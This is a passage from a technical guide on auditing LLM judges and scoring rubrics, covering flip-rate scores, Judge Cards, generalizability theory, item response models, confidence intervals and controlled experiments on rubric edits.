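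U is a poor basis for a score because it is the share of flips that are unreasonable, not the share of verdicts. Suppose two judges both have perfect direction. The first has an excess flip rate of 0.3%, but all its flips are unreasonable, so U is 1 and its score is 0. The second is a worse judge, with an excess flip rate of 10% and 20% of its flips unreasonable, yet it scores 1 − 5 × (0.04 + 0.06) = 0.50.

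U also includes noise. In the samples for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-sol, 100 of the 150 ASSEBench cases were clear, and three of the five rewrites were meant to be equivalent. If noise alone caused the flips and spread them evenly, (100/150) × (3/5) = 40% of them would count as unreasonable, so GPT-5.6-sol's 31% is no evidence of a problem with wording. Noise probably flips clear cases less often than ambiguous ones, so the baseline may be below 40%, but it is not zero. GPT-5.4-mini judged equal numbers of clear and ambiguous cases, which gives 30% by the same calculation. Part of its lead over the other judges may therefore come from the mix of cases.

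The formula's most serious omission is the number of strict-to-lenient flips. A judge that changes only one verdict out of 200, in the expected direction, gets a perfect score of 1 even though it almost completely ignores the policy. Detecting such judges is the main reason to test for changes of meaning.

The separate results are more useful than the score. The researchers publish them on a "Judge Card", which also records the judge's version, the policy, the settings, the date and any unreadable output. In the 245 usable records, 153 of Gemini's 735 verdicts on equivalent edits were unreadable. If each counts as a flip, Gemini's excess flip rate rises from 7.6% to 26.6% and its score falls from 0.41 to 0.03.

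A card applies only to the policy on it. The researchers repeated the test with a second policy and 150 ASSEBench records:

| Judge | Excess flips, first policy | Excess flips, second policy | Score, first policy | Score, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 6.1% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 4.3% | 0.28 | 0.66 |
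| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 1.9% | 0.03–0.41 | 0.45–0.65 |

GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest excess flips of the four to the most, and DeepSeek went from a low score to arguably the best. When the researchers later reran the first policy, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48, perhaps because its provider had updated the model. A team that picks a judge from someone else's card should repeat the test with its own rubric.

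### Reversing a criterion

A bigger change of meaning is to reverse a criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this for 1,000 HealthBench conversations. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, scored the same response under the original criterion and its reverse. It changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's.

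These numbers may overstate the problem, because a response can fail both a criterion and its reverse. The reverse of "The reply tells the customer that she can return the headphones" might be "The reply tells the customer that she can't return the headphones". A reply that only gives the shop's phone number fails both, so "not met" is the correct verdict for both. This could explain many of the unchanged verdicts, because the judge answered "not met" to both versions in 82.4% of cases for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama. An auditor can avoid the problem with a strict negation, such as "The reply does not tell the customer that she can return the headphones". However, some judges make mistakes on negated criteria, as Claude Haiku did with one from HealthBench.

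The judge answered "met" to both versions about as often as chance would predict, although doing so would usually be a contradiction. It did this for 0.8% of Gemma's responses and 3.1% of Llama's. For Gemma's responses, it answered "met" 133 times under one version and 51 times under the other. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, about 7 responses (133 × 51 / 1,000) would meet both by chance, and the actual number was 8. For Llama's responses, chance would give about 29, and the actual number was 31. A judge that applied the two versions as opposites should produce far fewer. Part of the overlap may occur because a response that addresses the topic at all is more likely to meet either version. Still, the counts are no evidence that this judge treated the criteria as opposites.

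The researchers also kept the criterion the same and reversed the response. Mistral-7B wrote one response to meet the criterion and another to violate it, which produced 493 valid pairs.

| Judge's verdicts | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Passed only the good response | 37.7% |
| Passed only the bad response | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 22.7% |

The judge was right about 59% of the good responses (37.7% + 21.7%) and 60% of the bad ones (37.7% + 22.7%), when guessing would give 50%. This is stronger evidence of a weak judge than the reversed criteria provide, because failing both responses must be wrong if the good one meets the criterion. However, some of the responses Mistral generated may not have been good or bad as intended, despite a manual check. The judge is also a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier models.

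### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of a criterion, without the conversation or the response. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the responses. They take this as a sign that a rubric's wording may influence the verdict independently of the response.

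The simpler explanation is that some criteria are met more often than others. Suppose 95% of the shop's replies are polite and 10% say how long refunds take. Someone who sees only the criteria can guess "met" for politeness and "not met" for refund times, and will match a perfect judge on 92.5% of verdicts. A better test would train the same classifier on human verdicts. If the human verdicts were much harder to predict than the judge's, the judge might be relying on the rubric's wording instead of the response.

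### Damaging the response

Writing a good and a bad response for every criterion takes a lot of work. It is easier to damage existing responses and see whether their total scores fall. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences at random, or added irrelevant text.

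Reversing the meaning of sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and lowering a score by even a quarter often required changing more than 35% of the sentences.

*RubricRobustness* treats the graders' weak reaction to padding as a blind spot, but the rubric may be at fault. Adding three sentences about the history of headphones to a perfect reply shouldn't affect any of the five criteria in the repaired headphones rubric, so a perfect judge would still give it 10 out of 10. If the shop dislikes padding, it needs a criterion that penalizes it. Before blaming the judge, an auditor should name the criterion that the damage ought to affect. If there isn't one, the test has found an omission in the rubric.

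*RubricAtlas* (2026), which scores long research reports on the questions they should answer, offers a more precise version of this test. In 30 reports, the researchers deleted all the text that answered one question. The average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Scores on questions whose answers included none of the deleted text changed by only about 0.03, roughly as much as on a repeat run, so the drop was a response to the missing content and not just to a shorter report. However, the score fell for only 20 of the 27 targeted questions with one judge and 22 with the other.

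The researchers also padded the reports with 40% irrelevant text to test whether padding could earn extra points. They therefore counted an unchanged score as a good result, whereas Sharma, Kenstler and Liu wanted the score to fall. Neither judge gave the padded reports detectably higher scores, but with 30 reports the test could rule out only gains of more than about 3 points.

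## Separating the sources of variation and sizing the audit

Scores can change with the judge, the wording or the run. An auditor who knows how much each contributes to the variation can decide whether to use the next thousand requests for more judges, wordings or runs. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates all three contributions from one experiment.

Most researchers date the theory to a 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, although the underlying research began in the 1960s (Brennan and Liao, 2020, *Generalizability Theory References*). Older test theory split a score into a true score and a single error term. Cronbach and colleagues argued that a score depends on the questions, examiner and day chosen, and that other choices would often have been just as acceptable. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote their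 definition of the ideal score as "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". For the headphones shop, this would be a reply's average score over every judge, wording and run that the shop would accept.

### What a crossed design measures

In a crossed design, every judge scores every response under every wording. The scores then vary for several reasons:

- Responses: some replies are better than others, which is what the shop wants to measure.
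- Severity: one judge or wording gives lower scores to every reply, or a rewording makes one judge stricter.
- Response by judge: judges disagree about which replies are better.
- Response by wording: a rewording raises some replies' scores and lowers others'.
- Residual: run-to-run noise and anything else the design doesn't separate.

Analysis of variance estimates how much variance comes from each source. In an exercise from Brennan's 1992 teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, 100 people write on five essay topics, and six raters score every essay. The mean square for person by topic, which reflects how unevenly people do across topics, is 1.60, and the residual mean square is 0.16. Subtracting the residual and dividing by the number of raters gives a person-by-topic variance of (1.60 − 0.16) / 6 = 0.24. Estimates can be slightly negative, and researchers usually set those to zero,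 as *CyclicJudge* (2026) does.

### A worked example

Suppose an audit of replies scored from 1 to 5 finds a variance of 0.40 for responses, 0.12 for response by judge, 0.06 for response by wording and 0.24 for the residual. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in final scores that comes from real differences between responses:

G = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sw/n_w + σ²_e/(n_j × n_w × n_r))

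The four variances appear in the same order as above. n_j, n_w and n_r are the numbers of judges, wordings and runs that the shop averages over. With three judges, one wording and one run, the error is 0.12/3 + 0.06 + 0.24/3 = 0.18, so G = 0.40/0.58 = 0.69.

| Judges | Wordings | Runs of each | Calls per reply | Error variance | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
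| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | Endless | Endless | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Repeat runs reduce only the residual. With one judge and one wording, even unlimited runs would leave an error of 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18, so G could not exceed 0.69. This limit assumes the whole residual is run-to-run noise. If half of it comes from particular combinations of response, judge and wording, the limit falls to 0.40/0.70 = 0.57.

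Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a similar example with simulated scores. Repeat runs of one model and prompt had a median alpha of 0.93, but G was only 0.74 for a single score once other models and prompts counted as sources of error. Five runs raised G to 0.78, while two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88 with only four calls. Kishore also built in a bias toward long responses. Because all the simulated models shared this bias, the analysis counted its effect as real differences between responses, so a high G doesn't rule out a shared bias.

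### The limit in real data

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured a similar limit with real judges. The study compared whole AI systems, so system-by-judge variance took the place of response-by-judge variance. Because asking more questions does not reduce this variance, G for a single judge could not exceed 0.60 on questions from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. That figure came from a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With the six current judges, the limit was 0.80.

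Changing the instructions helped about as much. On a matched set of questions and judges, the limit rose from 0.62 with a general 0-to-5 rubric to 0.80 with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for some questions. Asking judges which of two responses was better raised it to 0.99 in a smaller test, but systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their response came first. A team that only needs to pick the better chatbot could therefore compare pairs in both orders, but this won't show whether either chatbot's replies are good enough to send.

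### Ranking responses and applying a pass mark

If only the ranking of the replies matters, the auditor can leave out severity, as with the intraclass correlation. If the replies must reach a pass mark, such as 4 points, the auditor adds the severity variances to the error, dividing each by the number of judges or wordings as before. Brennan calls the resulting coefficient the index of dependability.

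Suppose differences in severity add a variance of 0.05 for judges and 0.02 for wordings. With one judge and one wording, the error variance rises from 0.42 to 0.49, the coefficient falls from 0.49 to 0.40/0.89 = 0.45, and the standard error is √0.49 = 0.70 points. With three judges and three wordings, the coefficient is 0.78 and the standard error is 0.33 points, so a reply that scores 4.2 is still too close to the pass mark for a confident decision.

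Judges' severity can matter much more than in this example. *CyclicJudge* scored answers from five models, and for each model the variance due to judges' severity was at least half the variance between scenarios.

If the shop will use only one judge, the auditor can treat that judge as fixed. Its tendency to rate certain replies higher or lower than other judges do then counts as part of what the shop wants to measure, so G for ranking rises from 0.49 to (0.40 + 0.12)/0.82 = 0.63. The higher figure applies only to that judge and doesn't show whether another judge would agree.

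These coefficients don't measure the percentage of correct decisions. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. With a pass mark of five items, the model made the right decision on 92.8% of the 180 answers with readable verdicts. A version of the dependability index designed for pass marks was 0.60 for the model's verdicts and 0.54 for the error-free labels. A team that wants to know how often its decisions are right has to compare them with correct labels.

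Like agreement, these coefficients depend on which responses the auditor chooses. If the replies in the worked example were more alike, with a variance of 0.10 instead of 0.40, G for one judge and one wording would fall from 0.49 to 0.19, even if the judge's errors stayed the same size. With any reliability figure, an auditor should therefore report how widely the responses vary in quality.

### What drives physicians' disagreement

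Borgohain and Mariathas used a simple version of this method on HealthBench's physician verdicts. They found that 15.8% of the variance in verdicts came from which criterion the physicians applied and 2.4% from differences in physicians' strictness. The other 81.8% was residual.

The 81.8% residual includes real differences between responses as well as disagreement, because the model has no term for the individual case. We can roughly separate the two using the disagreement rate. With two physicians per case, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.225/2 = 0.1125, which is about 62% of the total variance of 0.181. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 60% for other disagreement about the same response. The rest of the residual, about 22% of the total variance, comes from real differences between cases.

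In a separate analysis, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method. Disagreement rates for HealthBench's seven groups of criteria ranged from 19.2% to 30.0%, so lowering every group to the lowest rate would cut the overall rate of 22.5% by about 3 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas's results suggest that repairing only the few worst criteria would have little effect. The results don't fully support their broader conclusion that better rubrics alone won't remove the limit on agreement, because the analysis compares existing criteria with one another and so can't detect a fault that all of them share. If all 34 criteria are too general, rewriting all of them could reduce disagreement everywhere.

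Missing information is a more promising target. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. An auditor could therefore give raters the missing facts, or state in the criterion what to do without them. This wouldn't resolve most disagreements, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation.

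### Estimating quality and severity together

Generalizability theory describes a panel as a whole. To find out which judge is strict and adjust for it, an auditor can use an item response model, which estimates the quality of each response and the severity of each judge from the same scores. Testing programs have long used many-facet Rasch models to do this for human raters. For a yes-or-no criterion, a simple version is

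P(met) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(quality − difficulty − severity)))

Suppose a reply's quality is 1 point above the criterion's difficulty. A rater with severity 0 has a 73% chance of passing it, and a rater with severity 2 has a 27% chance. We can therefore use the model to adjust for a reply getting the stricter rater. This requires some overlap in the replies that raters score. Otherwise, low scores from one rater could mean either a strict rater or worse replies. In *Generalizability Theory*, a help page for Rasch software, Linacre suggests having raters at every test center score the same videotaped performances.

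Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied a related model to seven language-model judges. Their graded response model handles scales with several levels:

P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the quality of the response, βₖ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α is how sharply the judge separates better responses from worse ones. The researchers gave each judge four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They fitted the model to each judge separately, with its own α and βₖ for each version, so the results compare a judge's severity under different wordings, not the severity of different judges.

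The first phase tests whether a judge is consistent, using two statistics. One measures whether responses with the same score are about equally alike in quality under all four prompts, and it should be at most 0.10. The other, marginal reliability, is the share of variance in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and it should be at least 0.7. The second phase compares the judge's quality estimates with ones based on human scores, both on their overall distribution and on the gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring responses.

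No judge met both standards on every criterion. For judgments of images, marginal reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96), but every judge was too sensitive to the prompt. Combining more detailed instructions with step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-4o's prompt consistency on the naturalness of chatbot replies from 0.28 to 0.01 (lower is better). But adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed instructions made GPT-4o mini less consistent on all five criteria. In the second phase, judges' quality estimates for summary coherence rose with human scores, but in one of the image tasks they leveled off or fell as human scores rose.

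The statistics miss some problems. If a rewording lowered every score by one point, responses that shared a score before would still share one, so the prompt-consistency statistic wouldn't change. The comparison of distributions ignores which response got which estimate, so a judge could match people's distribution while ranking the responses in reverse.

The 0.7 standard is also questionable. Choi and colleagues write that a judge with low marginal reliability "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge", but Zhu objects that marginal reliability depends on how much the scored responses vary. It also depends on the scale. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point naturalness scale with a five-point one, the same judges' marginal reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95.

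### How many responses to score

The Wilson interval is a good choice for percentages such as agreement or accuracy. Yang and colleagues used it for their judges' accuracy. If two raters agree on 80% of responses, the 95% intervals are:

| Responses | Interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% |
| 1,600 | 78% to 82% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many responses. The number of failing responses may matter more than the total. If only six of 100 responses break a rule and the judge catches five, the confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 44% to 97%. Adding responses that break the rule would narrow the interval.

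These intervals assume that the responses are independent, but replies from one conversation or summaries of one article often share difficulties. Suppose 400 replies come from 40 conversations of ten replies each, and errors within a conversation correlate at 0.2. The formula for correlated criteria then gives an effective sample size of 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 143 independent replies.

The auditor can allow for this by resampling whole conversations:

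1. Draw 40 conversations at random from the 40, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the replies and verdicts from each conversation drawn.
3. Recalculate the statistic.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results.

This also works for kappa and alpha. Han and Kim used 10,000 such resamples. In Zhu's experiment, the judge's error rate was 4.7%, and resampling by question gave an interval of 2.6% to 6.9%. Treating all 1,800 verdicts as independent would have given an interval less than half as wide, about 3.8% to 5.8%.

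Stable variance estimates need enough judges and wordings as well as many responses. Shavelson and Webb describe simulations in which stable estimates required at least 800 scores and at least eight conditions of each kind, such as eight judges and eight wordings. A design with 150 responses, three judges and three wordings gives 1,350 scores but has too few judges and wordings. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance in severity among three models was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings, since they are easy to add, and treating the judges as fixed if there are only a few.

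The audit may be inexpensive. Han and Kim paid $237 for 129,770 requests. At that price, scoring 150 replies on five criteria with three judges, eight wordings and two runs (36,000 requests) would cost about $66, though long explanations or larger models would cost more.

### Groups of judges and families of tests

Three of the five judges in Han and Kim's panel are from Anthropic, so a simple average gives Anthropic's models 60% of the weight. Averaging those three first would weight the three developers equally. The auditor can also leave out one developer at a time to see whether the conclusion depends on any one of them. The five open-weight judges Anand tested disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them. *JudgeSense* adjusted its intervals for related models, but with only two or three developers, reporting each developer's results separately is safer.

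Testing many criteria raises the chance of a false alarm. If the auditor runs independent tests at the 5% level on 20 criteria that have no real fault, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

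With five criteria and p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, the limits are 0.010, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Only the first two p-values are below their limits, although four are below 0.05. The correction also makes real faults harder to detect, so an auditor who is only choosing which criteria to reread can skip it.

### Replacing the judge

A newer or larger judge won't necessarily be more accurate on a given task. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases on four sets of human judgments. Of 18 comparisons between neighboring models, only two differences remained significant after Holm's correction, both from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next one up.

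Results also varied by task. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest raised accuracy from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, but lowered it from 59.5% to 53.0% on technical questions. The technical set had only 200 examples, so the drop may be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to expect a larger model to improve accuracy on those questions.

Taking more votes from the same judge helped little because its errors on repeat runs were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% on LLMBar with one vote and 48.2% with five.

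When a team replaces a judge, the old and new judges should both score the same human-labeled responses. Suppose each gets 320 of 400 right, but 20 of the old judge's correct verdicts become wrong and 20 of its errors become correct. Accuracy is unchanged, yet 40 responses get a different verdict. McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used, compares those two counts to check whether one judge is more accurate. Because the counts are equal here, the test shows no difference, so the auditor should also report that 10% of verdicts changed.

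### What to record and when to repeat the audit

An audit record needs at least the details on a Judge Card, which many published evaluations leave out. Anand found that 91% of the papers in an audit of published judge evaluations named the judge model, but only 39% gave its version. The record should also include:

- The raw outputs and the identifier of each one. In Anand's experiment, the software initially returned a saved copy of the first answer for 99.8% of repeat requests, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. The identifiers revealed the problem.
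- The number of unreadable outputs for each criterion and source. Zhu lost 30 of 210 responses this way, including every answer to two of the 15 questions. Counting those 30 as wrong decisions lowers accuracy at a pass mark of five from 92.8% to 79.5%.
- The number of responses each comparison used. If two judges fail to produce readable verdicts on different responses, the auditor should compare them only on the responses that both could score.

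The shop should retest after any change to the judge, the prompt, the settings or the software that reads the judge's output. Providers can also update a model without notice, so the shop should keep a fixed set of labeled replies and rescore it regularly. If the provider announces that it will retire a judge, the shop should score the set with both the old and new judges while the old one is available. Otherwise it can't tell whether a later change in scores comes from the replies or from the new judge.

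## Editing a rubric and measuring what the edit did

A rewrite that looks clearer can still make scores worse, so an auditor should test every repair as an experiment:

1. Divide the human-labeled responses into a development set and a test set, keeping responses from the same conversation or article together.
2. Use the development set to find failing criteria and write the edits.
3. Freeze the new rubric.
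4. Score the test set with the old rubric, the new one, and a control version that has similar edits to criteria that seemed fine.
5. Measure agreement among judges and agreement with people separately.

The separate test set is necessary because an edit written to fix ten particular replies will usually fix those ten, even if it doesn't help with others. The control shows whether the choice of criterion mattered, since a rewrite or an extra example might help with any criterion.

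Suppose the headphones shop's judge matches its human raters on 240 of 300 test replies under the old rubric.

| Version | Errors fixed | Correct verdicts lost | Matches with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | | | 240 |
| New | 30 | 15 | 255 |
| Control | 14 | 12 | 242 |

McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the new rubric's gain. The control changed 26 verdicts, some of them probably because of run-to-run noise, but produced almost no gain. The auditor should read the 15 replies that the judge got right under the old rubric and wrong under the new one, in case they share a feature that points to a new fault.

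The human labels have to reflect the standard the shop now wants. If the edit deliberately changes that standard, people need to label the test replies again.

### Choosing the edit

| What the auditor finds | Edit to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raters interpret a criterion differently | Clarify it, or add examples that pass and fail | The new wording may pick the wrong interpretation |
| Raters combine its parts differently | Divide it | The topic's weight changes unless the parts share it |
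| Good responses fail | Loosen it | Bad responses may pass too |
| Important differences don't affect the score | Add a criterion | It may overlap with an existing one |
| Minor points outweigh the main one | Reweight | The new weights may suit only the development set |
| It duplicates another criterion, or nobody can judge it | Delete it | The rubric may stop covering something important |

Reweighting is the cheapest edit to test, because the auditor can recalculate totals from stored verdicts.

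Comparing several responses to one task can reveal omissions that are hard to spot by reading the rubric alone. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add a "Total" column to a spreadsheet. One response uses formulas and another pastes in the same numbers, so only the first will update when the data change. A rubric that checks only the label and the totals gives both the same score.

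Their program looks for such differences and repairs the rubric. When it compared attempts by three models, it changed 20 rubrics that it had accepted after seeing only one attempt. AI agents reviewed 19 of these repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric, four were neutral and four made it worse, for instance by accepting a mistake that all three models had made. The agents also found that the benchmark's reference solution was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. If every strong model fails a criterion, the criterion may be wrong.

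The researchers repaired these rubrics and tested them on the same outputs, so the results don't show how well the repairs would work on new outputs. Repairs based on a single attempt made almost no difference. On one model's outputs, the rubrics passed 32.7% of wrong answers before repair and 32.1% after. *RubricCraft*'s rubrics passed fewer wrong answers than simpler model-written ones (29.5% compared with 42.6%), but Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute this to how the program first wrote them, with access to the reference solution.

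### Freezing the rubric before the test

People often change their criteria while grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine software practitioners graded a model that extracted names from tweets. Five added or wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns.

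Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, while one twice gave a bad grade to stay consistent with previous ones. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria may never settle completely, because new outputs keep raising questions. With nine participants and short sessions, the study can't establish that, but it does show why a rubric written before any grading is likely to need changes.

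Drift in the grading standards is useful on the development set, as long as raters regrade the earlier responses after each change. On the test set it would spoil the comparison, because raters would grade the first and last responses by different standards. If raters discover a new problem during the test, the auditor should address it in the next version of the rubric and test that version on new responses.

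### Examples, context and separate calls

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues tested several rubric edits on two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (May 2026). They measured agreement between the judge and people with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both rank every pair of responses in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

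The first task was scoring student essays on three topics. People had scored each essay overall with a holistic rubric and on four or five qualities, such as organization, with an analytic one. The researchers gave the judges the analytic rubric in three ways: all criteria in one call, each criterion in a separate call, and separate calls with added context and three example essays (high, medium and low). The table shows the judges' agreement with people, averaged across the criteria.

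| Judge and topic | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls, context and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, topic 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, topic 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, topic 6 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Llama, topic 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Llama, topic 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Llama, topic 6 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Adding context and examples improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 criteria, but it helped Llama little and slightly lowered its agreement on topic 1. Because the researchers added both at once, we can't tell which one helped GPT-4o. Separate calls did better than a single call on 12 of 13 criteria for Llama and on eight for GPT-4o.

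More example essays did not always improve GPT-4o's agreement with people. The original holistic rubrics had 10 to 18 examples. Cutting these to three lowered agreement from 0.44 to 0.39 on topic 1 and by less than 0.01 on topic 4, but raised it from 0.63 to 0.64 on topic 6. The examples for topics 1 and 4 came with explanations of their scores, and those for topic 6 did not, so the explanations may have helped more than the essays themselves.

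The second task was judging whether 250 responses followed their instructions. Three experts gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about its individual requirements.

| Rubric | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Holistic, three examples | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Analytic, one call | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Analytic, separate calls | 0.46 | 0.45 |
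| Analytic, separate calls, three examples | 0.47 | 0.43 |

When the judges answered all the questions in one call, they strongly favored "yes". Examples didn't help much when each question had its own call, perhaps because the examples came from other instructions with different questions.

Adding examples to the holistic rubric raised both judges' agreement with people, though not significantly. Agreement between the two judges fell from 0.75 to 0.72, so an auditor who tracked only that figure would have rejected a promising edit.

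Results also depended on how much the experts agreed with each other. With the holistic rubric and no examples, GPT-4o's tau was 0.79 on responses where all three experts gave the same score, 0.56 where only two did, and 0.22 where all three differed.

### How combining criteria affects the comparison

GPT-4o reached 0.54 with a holistic rubric and 0.46 with separate criteria. Huynh and colleagues suggest that this gap may come from how the answers were combined rather than from the use of separate criteria, because the share of "yes" answers treats all requirements as equally important. A response that meets four minor requirements and misses the main one gets 80%, but a person might give it a 2 out of 5.

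However, their description of the calculation suggests that these figures compare individual answers, without combining them. In that case, the two figures have different maximums. People's answers have only two values, while the judge's score is a probability that can differ slightly for every response. If people answer "yes" half the time, such a judge can't score above about 0.71, even if it ranks every "yes" above every "no". If they answer "yes" 80% of the time, the maximum is 0.57. An average of three scores from 1 to 5 has a higher maximum because it has more possible values, so the comparison doesn't show which rubric is better.

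Combining did matter when the researchers compared overall essay scores with criterion scores. They ranked essay A above essay B only if A scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one, a rule called Pareto dominance. Here are invented scores on three criteria:

| | Essay A | Essay B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 3 | A ranks higher |
| Judge | 4.1, 3.9, 3.2 | 4.2, 3.1, 3.0 | Undecided |

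The judge gives A a clearly higher total (11.2 to 10.3), but a difference of 0.1 on the first criterion leaves the pair undecided. People's whole-number scores often tie, which makes dominance easier to achieve. This may help explain a gap on topic 1, where GPT-4o's criterion scores reached a tau of at most 0.40 with people's overall scores, while people's criterion scores reached at least 0.54 with GPT-4o's overall scores.

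An auditor should choose the rule for combining criterion scores before the test and use it for both the original and the edited rubric. If the rubric's users add up weighted points in practice, the auditor should do the same in the test.

### Short examples and long elaborations

*ResearchRubrics* tested two edits to rubrics for long research reports and measured agreement with people by average F1 on met-or-not-met verdicts. Adding a few short examples in parentheses to each criterion raised agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand the criteria with qualifiers and more examples lowered it by 19 to 22 points (for example, from 0.76 to 0.56 on Gemini's reports).

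The researchers attribute the drop in agreement to changes in the criteria's meaning and emphasis. The human verdicts were probably based on the original criteria. If so, a judge that faithfully applied an expanded criterion would agree with them less whenever the expansion had changed the standard. Either way, the expanded rubric no longer measured what the experts had in mind.

Han and Kim later told Claude Opus 5.5 to rewrite rubrics without adding anything new, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three datasets. This suggests that adding detail to a rubric is riskier than rewording it, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

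### Editing the criteria that judges dispute

Han and Kim mainly asked whether disagreement among judges can guide rubric repairs without new human labels. They used SummEval, HealthBench and USR Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split the SummEval and USR rubrics into sub-criteria and left HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria unchanged.

The five judges then gave a verdict on every sub-criterion for the development set, 20% of the data. For each part of a rubric, the researchers picked the sub-criteria the judges disagreed on most, up to five and never more than half. The editor received the disputed responses and the judges' reasons, then rewrote each chosen sub-criterion once. It could also be given examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

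The judges scored the other 80% of the data with six versions of each rubric:

- the original guidelines
- a published judging prompt, or one based on it
- a rewrite by the editor, which knew nothing about the disagreements
- the original as a list of sub-criteria
- that list with the disputed sub-criteria edited
- that list with an equal number of other sub-criteria edited, as a control

The researchers had decided in advance to count a rise in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. The table compares the list whose disputed sub-criteria were edited with the original and the control, with intervals in parentheses.

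| Dataset | Judges' alpha, compared with original | Judges' alpha, compared with control | Agreement with people, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

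On SummEval, editing the disputed criteria raised alpha by 0.090 over the unedited list, while the control edits raised it by 0.016, so the choice of criteria clearly mattered. Agreement with experts did not detectably improve, however. Results on the other two datasets did not meet the preset standard for alpha. On HealthBench, agreement with physicians fell, but the drop was not significant after Holm's correction.

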